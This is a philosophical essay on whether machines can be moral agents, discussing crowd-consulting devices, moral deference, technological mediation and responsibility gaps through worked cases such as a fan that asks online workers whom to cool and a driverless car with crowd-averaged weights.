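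Another reply is that we can't observe other people's experiences either, so we infer them from behaviour. Behdadi and Munthe report a proposal by Johansson that we should treat a machine that behaves like a moral agent as if it had the right mental states. They add that it may be better to include some machines wrongly than to exclude a real moral agent. Language models have weakened this reply, because they learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who have feelings, and so would produce the words of somebody with feelings whether or not they had any. A model's "I'm so sorry" is therefore poor evidence of sympathy, even though the same words from a neighbour would be good evidence. This is a reason to doubt that machines are conscious, but it doesn't show that none are.

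### Rules and right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised two objections in 2015. They are easier to judge separately. One concerns rules:

1. No list of rules, however long, captures what morality requires in every situation.
2. A machine can do only what a list of rules tells it to do.
3. So no machine can reliably judge what morality requires.

Asimov's laws illustrate the first premise. One forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Moor points out that a robot that obeyed it might have to roam the world preventing accidents, and that a robot secretary would interfere with any plan that carried some risk.

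The second premise is the weak one. As Formosa and Ryan observe, nobody can write down the rules for playing Go like a master, yet programs have learned to play that well. A model trained on moral judgements contains no list of moral rules either. Delphi's verdict on killing a bear, for example, depended on the reason, although no programmer had written a rule about bears.

Sison and Redín reply that such a machine is still following an algorithm. It is, but the algorithm's instructions are for multiplying and adding numbers, not for deciding what is right. Similarly, a brain obeys the laws of chemistry, but we don't conclude that its owner lives by a moral code written in chemistry. To sustain the objection, its defenders would have to show that no computation could produce good moral judgement, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody can write morality down. Moor adds that people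 have no procedure that always gives the right answer, and we don't hold that against them.

The objection about reasons is stronger, because it would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

1. To make a moral decision, one must act for the right reasons, and doing the right thing is not enough.
2. Acting for the right reasons requires conscious experience, practical wisdom, and intuitions that one can weigh against one's principles.
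3. A machine could never have these.
4. So a machine cannot make moral decisions, even if its choices are as good as a person's or better.

Sison and Redín give the example of a rich politician who hands money to the poor so that photographers will see him. A generous man might hand the same amount to the same people, and the two acts would look identical even though only the second is generous.

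Behdadi and Munthe reply that the third premise assumes what it is supposed to prove. Beliefs, desires and practical wisdom may also be dispositions. If believing that it is raining largely consists of being disposed to take an umbrella, expect wet streets and so on, a machine could have beliefs. Moor makes a related point using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. For example, we say that a word processor "thinks" we have misspelt a word, and this helps us predict what it will do whether or not it thinks anything.

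The example of the politician suggests how to make this reply more precise. If the photographers leave, the politician stops giving, while the generous man carries on. We can tell their reasons apart by what would change their behaviour, and we can test a machine in the same way. Its verdict should change when a morally relevant fact changes and stay the same when only the wording does. Delphi's answers about the bear pass the first half of this test. Some language models of 2024 failed the second half, because their answers to the same trolley dilemmas depended on the language of the question. Newer models may do better, and those failures do not show that no machine could ever pass.

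Susan and Michael Anderson, who build ethical software, ask only that a machine do the right thing and be able to cite an acceptable ethical principle for it. But the politician can cite one as well. A language model can write a fluent justification for a verdict it reached in some other way, so its explanation alone is weak evidence of why it gave the verdict. A better test is to change the facts and see whether the verdict changes as it should. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would not accept even a machine that passed, because they think something besides the pattern of responses is necessary, which brings their argument back to the one about consciousness.

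### Blame and punishment

1. A moral agent must be a fitting target for blame and punishment when it does wrong.
2. Blame fits only those who can feel something like shame or remorse, and punishment only those who can suffer it.
3. Machines can do neither.
4. So machines are not moral agents.

The most promising reply is to reject the first premise. According to Behdadi and Munthe, philosophers usually hold that responsibility requires moral agency, not the other way round. Someone can be capable of doing wrong without being to blame on a particular occasion. Floridi and Sanders go further and hold that a machine can be a source of evil even though blaming it is never appropriate. People can instead censure it, modify it or take it out of use. Moor likewise suggests that we treat a faulty machine as causally responsible and repair it.

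A wrong act normally reflects badly on the agent who did it. If a machine can be a moral agent and do wrong but can never be blamed, that connection is broken, and there may be harms for which nobody is to blame. Someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve blame will suspect that "moral agent" means little when applied to such a machine.

One can also keep the first premise and reject the second. Some philosophers justify blame by its effects, above all that it improves people's conduct. *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 review by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, cites a proposal by Tigard for rewards and punishments of this kind for machines. Developers already adjust language models by scoring their answers. But improving behaviour isn't enough to make something punishment, since repairing a car's brakes also improves what the car does. An account based on effects seems to leave out the wrongdoer's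 recognition that the criticism is justified. The review also cites Hallamaa and Kalliokoski, who argue that machines lack the reflective self-control this recognition requires. A model can write an apology, but again the words alone don't show whether it has accepted any criticism.

Reiter and colleagues describe research by Sullivan and Fosso Wamba in which people who saw a harm as intentional often blamed the AI itself as well as its developers and the company. This is useful to know for anyone who puts a machine in a hospital, but it doesn't show that the machine deserves the blame, since people also get angry at objects that can't be responsible for anything, such as doors.

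### Good verdicts and moral agency

Moor proposes to measure a machine's ethical competence as we measure a person's, either by comparing its decisions with those of people or by asking it for justifications. He prefers justifications, because people disagree about the decisions. He would accept that a machine was competent in some area if its justifications there were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers.

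This test is easy to run on language models, but its results are easy to misread. Suppose readers compare a model's advice on family quarrels with an experienced ethics columnist's, without knowing which is which, and rate the model's more highly. This shows that readers find the advice good, but it may still be wrong, as any popular verdict may. Even if the advice is right, it doesn't follow that the model would act on it if it ran a household, because giving advice and controlling a machine are different tasks. If the model did act well, whether it is an agent would still be an open question. The quality of its advice wouldn't settle that question either, since a book can contain wiser advice than most people would give without being an agent.

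A poor score on a test of moral judgement does not rule out moral agency, just as a high score does not establish it. A cruel man who gives terrible advice is still a full moral agent, which is why we blame him. If agency depended on good verdicts, we could not blame someone whose verdicts were bad enough.

Studies that compare language models' choices with people's, such as Takemoto's comparisons with the Moral Machine's visitors, do not show whether the models understood the dilemmas.

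For many purposes, a machine's competence is what matters. Moor imagines a machine that distributes aid after a hurricane. It would have to decide whom to help first, and might do so more fairly than the disorganised relief effort after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Most people waiting for aid would care more about how well the machine chose than about whether it was conscious.

Even if a machine judges well, people may have good reason not to let it decide for them. Moor gives the example of a robot that knows what somebody ought to have for her next meal. She may reasonably prefer to choose for herself, even if she chooses worse. Writers on machine ethics often confuse three separate questions: whether a machine can judge well, whether it is a moral agent, and whether people should let it decide.

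### Whether anyone should build one

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that nobody had given a good reason to build artificial moral agents, meaning robots that reason morally without a person's direct input at the time. They think engineers should build safe machines instead. For example, a sensor can stop a lift door from crushing someone without the door having to reason morally. If every machine that could hurt someone needed moral reasoning, even toasters would need it. They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog works among sick and frightened people, but nobody expects it to make decisions about their care.

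Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would limit where a machine operates if it is too complex to predict. The Go program AlphaGo makes moves that its designers cannot foresee, but it does no harm because it can only play Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry that people will lose the skill of making moral choices if they leave those choices to machines. And they doubt that designers know which uses of a machine to prevent. For example, a car that won't start when the driver has been drinking could stop a woman who has had a few drinks from escaping a violent partner.

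Formosa and Ryan agree that safety is enough for a toaster, but they argue that it is not enough in three kinds of case: when doing nothing lets somebody come to harm, when the machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's, and when safety conflicts with some other value. A robot that is merely safe can avoid knocking a man into a river and still leave him there if he falls in. A robot concerned only with safety might force medicine on a patient who has decided to refuse it. In such cases, they argue, a machine needs to reason morally if handing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. They think the example of the woman and the car supports their view, because an ordinary breath-test lock cannot consider her reasons at all. They also reply to the worry about lost skills, arguing that people could still practise these skills in friendships,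 elections and the rest of their lives.

Formosa and Ryan have shown that designers cannot avoid moral questions by thinking only about safety, but it is less clear that the machine has to do the moral reasoning. A written rule is inadequate when nobody foresaw the situation and there is no time to ask a person, but these two conditions seldom occur together. When a car is about to crash, there is no time to ask, but there are also few options, and a legislature can decide beforehand how the car should choose among them, as Germany's did in part. A care robot meets many unforeseen problems, but when a patient refuses a pill, there is usually time to phone a nurse. The hurricane is a better example for Formosa and Ryan, because thousands of urgent requests could arrive at once and no staff could consider each of them. So there is a case for some machines to reason morally, but fewer than their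 examples suggest.

Part of the disagreement is about what the term "moral agent" covers. Formosa and Ryan's simplest moral agent is a car that counts pedestrians, and many opponents of artificial moral agents could accept a car with a fixed rule like that. They object to giving machines open-ended authority over moral questions, which this car does not have.

Some writers say debating artificial moral agents is pointless because they are inevitable. Sison and Redín answer that landmines and nuclear weapons already exist, and no government has a duty to use them or to invent better ones. Reiter and colleagues add that bans and regulation have redirected technologies before. Of the ten papers from 2017 to 2024 that they compared, only Formosa and Ryan's openly favoured developing such agents. Two were clearly against, and seven took no side. A single reviewer chose the papers by following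 citations, so the count is weak evidence of what philosophers in general think.

### Asking about practices instead

Behdadi and Munthe think the debate about what machines are has become unproductive. Its participants use "moral agent" in so many ways that their claims often don't contradict each other, and resolving the debate would not determine what a hospital should do with its robots. They propose asking instead how far machines should take part in human practices in which we normally assume that everybody is a moral agent, a question that can be discussed without using that term.

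A hospital considering a language model for its ethics committee could then decide separately on each task the model might do, without first establishing whether the model is conscious. It might let the model list considerations the members have overlooked, since members can check the list. It might not give the model a vote, because a vote would give it power over patients who never agreed to that. And it would not let the model sign the decision, because a grieving family is entitled to question a person who can be held accountable for the answer.

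A machine's capacities can still matter. When the hospital asks who should apologise to a family, for example, it matters whether the one apologising can be sorry. Behdadi and Munthe accept that consciousness, rationality and independence may still count, but they want people to say which practice each one matters for, and why. Stenseke's doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), proposes a theory to join the approach that starts from a machine's capacities with the one that starts from human practices.

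Their suggestion that it is better to count too many machines as moral agents than too few looks doubtful once we consider particular practices. Leaving out a machine that is a moral agent would be an injustice to it, but treating a machine as one when it isn't also does harm, for example when people blame a robot and forget about the company that sold it. Which mistake is worse depends on the practice, and for blame it may well be worse to include a machine wrongly.

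Behdadi and Munthe also describe a difficulty with their own approach, which they call the demarcation problem. A test strict enough to keep machines out of a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, while a looser test that admits all of those people may also admit machines that don't belong. If members of the ethics committee had to show consistent moral reasoning under questioning, a language model might pass and a tired, inarticulate nurse might fail. The hospital could reserve the seats for human beings, but it would then have to explain why being human matters, which is the subject of the dispute about consciousness, reasons and blame.

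## Whether a machine that always asks is more than a tool

Even if some machines could judge moral questions for themselves, a machine that consults a crowd leaves the judging to people. The Ethical Things fan, for example, turns towards whichever guest a stranger picks. That seems to make it a tool, something people use to carry out their own decisions. The argument has three premises.

1. A moral agent decides what to do from its own grasp of the moral reasons.
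2. A machine that consults a crowd takes its verdict from other people.
3. Anything that takes its verdict from others only transmits their decision.
4. So the machine only transmits a decision, and is not a moral agent.

The first premise is too strict. It should say only that a moral agent is *able* to decide from its own grasp of the reasons. A man who has not slept for two days may let his sister decide whether their father should go into a care home, but he is still a moral agent because he still has the ability to decide such things. The revised premise still rules out the fan, which would lack this ability even if it tossed a coin instead of consulting a crowd. Consulting a crowd therefore takes no agency away from the fan. A machine that did have the ability would keep it when it asked for help, as the tired man does.

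The third premise is false of people. A soldier who passes on an order to shoot prisoners is transmitting someone else's decision, but he also does wrong himself, because he could have recognised what the order was and refused. A verdict's source matters less than whether the one carrying it out could assess it. The second premise takes longer to test, because a crowd supplies only part of what the machine needs to act.

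### The Moral Decision Machine

In his University of Leeds doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) imagines a "Moral Decision Machine" that copies every moral decision from people and yet responds well to moral reasons.

1. In the distant future, computer scientists build a database of moral decisions that people made over hundreds of years. It has a "snapshot" for almost any circumstance, which records the physical facts around the decision, including the context, the relationships and the role of the person who acted.
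2. In a live situation, the machine gathers the same kinds of facts from sensors, internet searches and its memory.
3. It searches the database for a situation that is identical in every relevant respect.
4. It does exactly what the person in that snapshot did. If the situation changes significantly, it searches again.

Suppose a man has taken a hostage in a building with three entrances, it is two in the morning, and reporters are watching. The machine finds a matching past case and does what the human negotiator did, including explaining the plan and instructing the police.

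Gudmunsen uses this example to answer Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's objection about rules. He grants, for the sake of argument, that no list of rules captures morality. His machine doesn't need one, because it copies people who used their judgement. It also has no emotions, evolutionary history or human nature, so if it responds adequately to moral reasons, none of these is necessary for doing so.

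He appeals to supervenience to show that the machine responds to reasons and does not merely mimic people. Supervenience is the principle that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some ordinary fact. If the hostage-taking matches its snapshot in every relevant fact, the same moral reasons apply to both, so a choice that responded to those reasons in the snapshot also responds to them in the hostage-taking.

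Gudmunsen considers eight objections. One is that the machine isn't using its own judgement. He replies that a person who uses a calculator still acts for himself, and that the database is as much part of the machine as a brain is part of a person. Another objection is that the machine might copy a cautious negotiator for an hour and then, when talks stall, switch to one who storms buildings. He thinks this would look erratic but not incompetent, since most negotiators respond to roughly the same reasons. That seems too generous, because each negotiator's tactics made sense as part of a plan, and half of one plan followed by half of another may be worse than either.

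The greatest difficulty is in the third step. No two situations are identical, so the designers must set a margin of error for matching them. Gudmunsen wants it wide enough to keep the database manageable, but narrow enough for most people to agree that it respects every morally important difference. But if no list of rules captures what matters morally, a list probably can't capture which differences between situations matter morally either. Matching therefore seems to need the judgement that the machine was supposed to do without. A trained model could perhaps learn to match cases from examples, as Delphi learned to give verdicts. That would still answer the argument about rules, but the machine would then depend more on the trained model than on the database.

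Gudmunsen does not conclude that his machine is a moral agent. On his account, a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Responsibility requires autonomy, by which he means self-rule, not just running without direct control. He doubts that the machine is autonomous because it depends on moral deference, which is adopting a moral verdict because someone else gives it, without working out the reasons. The people in the snapshots never meant to advise anyone, but he points out that one can defer to a gesture or a demonstration. Whether deference undermines autonomy depends on what is wrong with deference, and philosophers disagree about that even when humans defer.

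### What people lose by deferring

In an example from the philosopher Alison Hills, which Gudmunsen quotes, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows is reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Few people would object if she had trusted her friend about whether animals suffer, or had asked for advice and then weighed it. But many feel that she should not have settled the moral question this way. Hills uses the term "pessimists" for people who think there are strong reasons against doing so.

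Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013), a survey of the dispute, treats moral understanding as six abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, reach the conclusion when told the reasons, and supply the reasons when told the conclusion. They can also do the last two in similar cases. People develop these abilities by practice, as they learn to ride a bicycle, so a friend cannot teach them in a sentence.

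Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it helps people judge new cases, and partly because an act has moral worth only if the agent does the right thing for the right reasons. Her example is a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right. Unlike the politician who gave money in order to be photographed, the shopkeeper means well, but he doesn't act for the reasons that make the act right.

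Other pessimists object to deference for different reasons. Robert Howell argues that a virtuous character is unified, while a verdict taken on trust may be unconnected to a person's feelings or other convictions. Andreas Mogensen argues that the beliefs that guide someone's life should express who she is. Sarah McGrath and Paulina Sliwa attribute the problem to the difficulty of identifying anyone with better moral judgement, not to deference itself. Hills replies that Eleanor needs only somebody who is right about this one question, and that any worry about ethical disagreement would count equally against trusting herself.

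Optimists have a good example in Peter, whom the philosopher Karen Jones describes. Peter opposes sexism but recognises it only when it is blatant. When women tell him that certain men are sexist, he can't see why, even after they explain. Jones thinks he should believe them. Markovits compares moral advice with a prescription. A patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it has a good reason to take it, so someone who follows sound moral advice may also act for a good reason. *A plea for moral deference* rejects the view that there are no moral experts to defer to.

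The two sides disagree less than their names suggest. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a philosopher's blog post, accepts that testimony gives people knowledge at best, but points out that something can be less than ideal without being bad. *Moral testimony pessimism* defends pessimism only as the claim that relying on testimony is in some way regrettable, which other considerations may outweigh. Hills herself says that some people would do better to find someone to tell them what to do. Both sides could then agree that Peter should listen to the women and that it would be better if he could see for himself. The kind of testimony also matters. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony that mainly calls for deference from cooperative testimony, which it argues can give the hearer understanding.

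### Whether machines defer

Pessimists about moral deference say that people who defer lose something, but the fan has nothing of that kind to lose. It could not have worked out the answer by thinking harder, and it has no character that someone else's verdict might fail to fit. So pessimism gives a designer no reason to avoid building a machine that asks. Gudmunsen similarly argues that it is as sensible for his own machine, which he calls "morally blind", to rely on people as it is for a blind man to rely on directions. But the comparison holds only if the person giving directions can see, and the fan's dials select advisers by background, not by judgement.

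He is less convincing about understanding. He credits the Moral Decision Machine with moral understanding because it responds adequately to moral reasons, although he has already granted that it might not be able to express, identify or understand those reasons. The machine does badly on Hills's list, because repeating a dead negotiator's explanation is not explaining in one's own words. Even if the machine did the right thing every time, its acts would have no more moral worth than those of the shopkeeper who was told to give correct change.

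Gudmunsen thinks the machine lacks autonomy because its actions do not come from its own capacities or values. If deference does undermine autonomy in this way, the machine is neither responsible nor a moral agent. He thinks many other systems may defer too, including those that people control directly, those trained on human feedback and, less clearly, language models trained on human writing.

This stretches the meaning of "deference". Peter has his own reason for deferring: he wants to avoid sexism and knows he is bad at spotting it. His deference is therefore an exercise of agency, unlike the request from the fan, which posts a job because it is programmed to. Learning from other people's corrections can't always count as deference either, for the same reason that a child's upbringing does not rule out moral agency later.

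Gudmunsen offers a better test in his next chapter. An action is not autonomous if its "causal source" is what another agent did. The causal source is, roughly, the earlier factor on which the action depends most reliably as circumstances vary. The direction the fan turns depends on the worker's number in this way, but a grown daughter's actions don't depend that way on her mother's corrections. Most designed machines fail the test because the causal source of their actions is what their designers did, so he thinks artificial moral agents would probably have to evolve.

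The pessimists' worry does apply to the fan's owner. By buying the fan, she has deferred in advance to strangers on every case that will arise, and she may never learn what they said. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry that people could lose moral skills when AI systems decide on hiring and lending. In *Against Moral Deference*, a paper in an undergraduate journal, Yang (2026) expects people to go on deliberating because machines cannot bear responsibility for the decisions. That may hold in a bank, which has regulators, but nobody checks whom a fan cools in a living room. A fan that displayed the worker's sentence before turning would at least give the owner something to consider.

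### Five things the crowd does not settle

Suppose a care robot consults a panel of strangers about moral questions. It works in an old man's home, but his daughter owns the robot. He has stopped taking his heart tablets and asks the robot not to tell her. Several things still have to be decided before and after the panel votes.

The first is that a dilemma exists. If the software treats a missed tablet as a routine fault, it sends the daughter a message and no question reaches the panel. The second is how to describe the dilemma. "A patient is refusing medicine he needs" and "A man has given up tablets that make him dizzy" could both be true, but they would probably get different votes. Someone must also choose the panel. If the daughter can set its members' age and religion, her father is in as bad a position as the fan owner's guests.

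Waiting for the panel also favors one side, because until the reply comes the robot must either tell the daughter or keep quiet, and keeping quiet is what the father asked for. If the panel replies in time in only seven cases out of ten, whoever chose the robot's default action has decided the other three cases.

| What has to be settled | Designer | Owner | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| That there is a dilemma | Writes the rule for when to ask, or picks the training examples | Can often switch the asking off | Only if a trained model picks out cases that no rule lists |
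| How to describe it | Writes the form that the software fills in | Seldom sees the question | Only if a model composes the question |
| Whom to ask | Chooses the website or panel | May set a profile | Only if a model selects advisers for each case |
| How long to wait | Sets the limit | May change it | Only if a model estimates how urgent the case is |
| What to do without an answer | Sets the default | May choose between defaults | Only if a model then makes its own choice |

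The software carries out all five steps, but we learn more about who settled each one by asking what would have to change for the result to be different. If somebody would have to rewrite a rule, the designer settled it, and if turning a dial would be enough, the owner did. A trained model is a harder case because it contributes something that no person decided. Its developer chose the examples, but may be unable to say why the model treated the old man's request as a moral question and a similar request as a routine one.

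Baum and Slavkovik divide machine moral reasoning into evaluation, assessment and decision, and a panel that ranks two options may contribute only to evaluation. The second premise is therefore only partly true. A consulting machine does more than transmit a verdict, because it helps to determine the verdict before asking and determines afterwards whether the verdict counts. This doesn't show that the machine is a moral agent, since a badly printed ballot can also change the result of an election.

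### Shaping a decision without making it

The ballot does what the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek calls mediation, which is the way a device shapes what people perceive, decide and do. *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008) explains mediation through the scans that Dutch hospitals offered to pregnant women. The first, at 10 to 12 weeks, dated the pregnancy and estimated the risk of Down's syndrome. The second, at 20 weeks, checked for defects while abortion was still legal under certain conditions.

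A prenatal scan influences how parents see their fetus. At 11 weeks, a fetus is about 8.5 centimetres long and weighs 30 grams, but on the screen it looks as big as a newborn baby and seems to float free, as if it were already outside its mother's body. The picture encourages parents to see a person, while the measurements that go with it present a patient who may have something wrong. Most importantly, the scan puts parents in the position of having to decide about the life of their unborn child. It doesn't settle that decision, since the picture may strengthen their attachment and the measurements may alarm them. Once the scan is available, refusing it is also a choice, so parents can't return to the situation before scans by refusing one.

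The fan's request has a similar effect on the worker who opens it. Before opening it, he had no opinion about two strangers in a room in another country. The job describes them as a fat body and a thin body competing for air, and makes him their judge. In *Materializing Morality*, Verbeek says that engineers do "ethics by other means" when they build things that shape how people act. Whoever wrote the fan's job description did ethics in this sense, regardless of how the workers replied.

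Verbeek then claims that moral agency belongs to people and things together. Selinger's *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory* introduces a symposium in which other philosophers attack this claim. Martin Peterson objects that the Matterhorn also shapes its climbers' experience, so by Verbeek's standard a mountain would share in moral agency. Ibo van de Poel adds that what is true of a whole need not be true of its parts, since a person can think but his leg can't. Verbeek replies that sharing in moral agency does not make a thing a moral agent, and that human beings do not have moral agency on their own either.

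The second half of that reply weakens it more than it helps. Everything Verbeek says about the scan remains true if the parents are the only agents and the scanner changes what they have to decide. If agency belonged jointly to the worker, the fan and the owner, a guest who felt insulted would have nobody in particular to argue with. Verbeek is right, though, that people who understand how a device shapes their choices can take responsibility for more, because they can then redesign it.

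In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) keeps the benefits of this approach without extending agency to things. He points out that we can argue with a driver but can only build, alter or remove a speed bump, and that calling both agents hides this difference. He proposes structural ethics alongside the ethics of individuals, to study the networks of people and things that produce a moral result. Anything in the network that helps determine the result is a moral factor. A factor can be positive or negative, judged against some moral principle, and intentional or accidental. It can affect an outcome or somebody's behaviour. A speed bump is an intentional positive factor in safe driving, while a pothole that happens to slow cars is an accidental one.

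The principle that a host should treat guests with equal respect shows how these distinctions apply to the fan. The option to divide the breeze fairly is a positive factor, which the designers included deliberately. The description of the guests by weight is a negative factor because it invites workers to choose on that basis. A designer could remove it by telling workers only how hot each guest feels. Structural ethics aims at such improvements, and designers can make them without first deciding whether the fan is more than a tool.

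The term "moral factor" is too broad to be very informative, since it applies to people and to objects such as potholes. Brey suggests a further term, "quasi-moral agent", for advanced systems that can deliberate about right and wrong, explain their decisions and accept criticism of them, but lack free will and feelings. A machine that only counts replies does not deliberate, so it is not even a quasi-moral agent. A machine that used a language model to write the question and weigh the answers might be one.

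### Four cases

Greta phones the same friend before every moral choice and does whatever he says. Hills would deny that her acts have moral worth. Yet if he told her to empty her mother's bank account and she did it, nobody would excuse her because she was only passing on his decision. She knows what theft is and could have refused. If an illness left her unable to question anything he said, we would excuse her, and she would be much more like the fan.

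An official has to close a village school because the district voted to close it, though he thinks the voters were mistaken. He contributed even less to the verdict than Greta, who at least picked her friend, but he has a reason to carry it out because the district was entitled to decide. If the district voted to bar one ethnic group from its schools, however, he ought to refuse. So a person can exercise moral agency in following a vote without judging the question on the ballot, provided that he judges whether the vote has authority over it. A machine that simply acts on the count would carry out either result because it doesn't make that judgment.

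A car that stores the crowd's weights is no more an agent than the fan, though it can look more independent because it asks nobody while driving. By Gudmunsen's comparison with the brain, the weights are the car's own, but its priorities still come from the crowd. Storing the answers only lets it act faster. A woman brought up to despise beggars can come to doubt what she learned when she gets to know one, because it conflicts with other things she cares about. The car has only its weights, which stay the same whatever happens on the road until an engineer installs new ones.

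The last machine can overrule the crowd, and how it does so matters a great deal. A designer could add a filter that rejects any reply mentioning a dislike of fat people. The fan would then discard the reply from the man in Nepal, but only because the designer had overruled him in advance, and a reply that expressed the same contempt in different words would get through.

Suppose instead that a language model reads each worker's sentence and rejects the man's reply because disliking a guest is no reason to leave him hot. The second premise is false for this machine, because it treats the worker's reply as advice. A designer could test whether the model responds to reasons by changing the worker's sentence while keeping his number the same. The model should reject "I don't like thin people" as readily as the original, accept "he has a fever", and give the same answers when the worker's spelling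 is poor. A machine that passed many such tests would have some of Hills's six abilities. Whether it was a moral agent would still depend on whether agency also requires consciousness or a capacity for remorse. Such a machine would also weaken the case for a crowd, because a household that trusts a model to reject bad answers could ask it for good ones instead.

A machine can be able to judge a reply without having the power to overrule it. Yang argues that a machine which must obey people in the end could still control its own deliberation, if it can point out conflicts, object and propose alternatives. If people insisted after it had objected, its act would be forced, like that of a coerced person. Yang has in mind a machine that chooses its own ethical standards, which goes far beyond any crowd-consulting design, but a designer could use the same arrangement in a simpler machine. The fan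 could hold still, show the owner the man's sentence and the model's objection, and let her decide whether to follow the sentence or ask somebody else.

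## Who is responsible when the crowd has chosen

If a fan's owner reads the worker's reason before the fan turns, she can be asked why she accepted it. Most machines that consult a crowd don't give anyone the chance to read the reason before they act. If one of these machines contributes to a serious injury, the victim's family will want to know who is responsible.

Some philosophers think that when a machine decides alone, sometimes nobody is responsible for what it does. Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. We normally hold manufacturers and operators responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that they lose that control when a machine changes its own rules as it learns, so nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm it causes. In 2007 Robert Sparrow gave the example of an autonomous weapon that bombs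 soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers did not foresee the attack, the officer who launched the weapon did not order it, and nobody can punish a weapon. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons in war.

Picking an outcome is not enough to make someone responsible for it, so letting a crowd choose may not close the responsibility gap. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) sets out three conditions for responsibility.

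- Control: the act would not have happened unless the person had freely chosen it and been able to carry it out.
- Intention: the person aimed at the act and did not do it by accident.
- Knowledge: the person knew what would follow and that it would be a harm.

These conditions excuse too many people if we apply them strictly. A driver who reads a text message and hits a cyclist did not intend the collision or know it was coming, but we blame him because he could have foreseen it. We should therefore ask what each person controlled, what he knew and what he could have foreseen.

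### A guest with heatstroke

Two guests share a hot room with the Ethical Things fan. Ivan is large and sweating heavily. Hana is thin and has almost stopped sweating, which can be a sign of heatstroke. The fan's software posts a job that describes each guest's size and level of sweating, as in the published example. A worker chooses Ivan and explains that he looks hotter. The fan turns to Ivan, and Hana collapses.

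The worker had control, because the fan acts on a single reply and a different number would have sent the air to Hana. But he had only the information in the job, which was misleading. He couldn't ask how old she was or have the fan call a doctor. If Hana's family asked why he chose Ivan, he could give a decent answer, so he is answerable but not to blame. If he had passed over Hana because he disliked thin people, he would deserve blame for that, even though he still could not have foreseen the heatstroke.

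If the owner is at home, she is the person most clearly at fault. She can see that Hana is confused and unwell, and can turn the fan by hand, fetch water and call an ambulance. If she is out, she controlled only the purchase and the dials, and choosing an adviser by background gave her no reason to expect medical judgement.

The designer wrote the question, the three options and the rule that the fan acts on any reply. He had never heard of Hana, but he could easily foresee this type of harm, since people use fans in hot weather and heat makes some of them ill. The coffee-machine question that Filip reports shows that Rebaudengo and Cherubini had thought about household devices and sick people. It would be unfair to judge their fan as a finished product, but a company that sold it would need to add a thermometer, a question about symptoms and an alarm.

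The crowd-work platform passed on the job without knowing anything about the room. It sets the terms of work and could let workers report dangerous requests. It would be at fault if workers had already warned it about such jobs and it had done nothing. The fan moved the air, but whether any machine could be to blame is a separate dispute.

There is no responsibility gap in this case. The owner and the designer answer for what happened, as they would have if the fan had decided by tossing a coin. The human adviser does not close a gap, because he had control but lacked the knowledge he would need to be responsible.

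### A car with a million voters

Suppose a taxi company runs a driverless car whose maker installed weights averaged from a million people's answers. The brakes fail. The car can save either two pedestrians or its passenger, Jonas, and it saves the pedestrians.

No voter controlled this outcome. Suppose that the pedestrians have a lead of 0.5, as they first did with Ana, Ben and Carl, but that it is now the average of a million people's leads. If a voter with very strong views had a lead of 10 for the pedestrians and reversed it to −10, the average would change by

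20 / 1,000,000 = 0.00002

To change what the car did, 25,000 voters would have had to choose differently. Under Courtenage's test, a person is responsible only if Jonas would have lived but for that person's choice, so none of the million voters is responsible.

But having only a tiny influence does not always excuse someone. If eight soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner at the same moment, each can truthfully say the prisoner would have died without his bullet. We still hold each of them responsible, because each knew what the squad was for and joined in. The car's voters lacked that knowledge, because they judged imaginary crashes on a website, never saw the one that killed Jonas, and may not have known that a car would use their answers. If a government had announced a binding vote, they would have known how their answers would be used, and Jonas's family could reasonably ask those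 who voted to spare the pedestrians to justify that choice.

The carmaker had far more control and knowledge than the voters. Its engineers chose the features, decided to average the weights and installed the result. They did not know about Jonas, but they had years to run the weights on thousands of simulated crashes and see whom the car would kill. The survey's organisers affected the answers by choosing the wording and leaving out any option for equal treatment. They could foresee this use of the data only if they knew of the carmaker's plans. The taxi company could not change the weights, but it was supposed to service the brakes. If it skipped the service, it is to blame for Jonas's death however good the weights were. Discussions of these dilemmas usually start after the brakes have failed, so it is easy to overlook the responsibility of whoever should have maintained them.

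| | Fan: control | Fan: knowledge and foresight | Car: control | Car: knowledge and foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker or voter | Picks a number that the fan obeys | Knows size and sweating; could not foresee heatstroke | One millionth of the average | Never saw the case; may not know that cars use the answers |
| Owner | If at home, can move the fan and call for help | If at home, can see that Hana is ill | Services the brakes but cannot change the weights | Can foresee that bad brakes kill |
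| Designer | Writes the question, the options and the rule for obeying | Can foresee that some guests will be ill | Chooses the features and the averaging, and installs the weights | Can test the weights on simulated crashes |
| Platform | Sets the terms of work and could take reports of danger | Knows nothing about the room | Words the survey and may control access to the data | Can foresee the use only if it knows the carmaker's plans |
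| Machine | Turns as the number directs | Has no grasp of what is at stake | Steers towards the highest score | Has no grasp of what is at stake |

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Matthias's gap is different because it can arise with a single owner and a single machine, if the machine's behaviour is unpredictable enough. The car's stored weights do not change as it drives, so they create no such gap, but a million voters greatly increase the number of people who contribute to its decisions.

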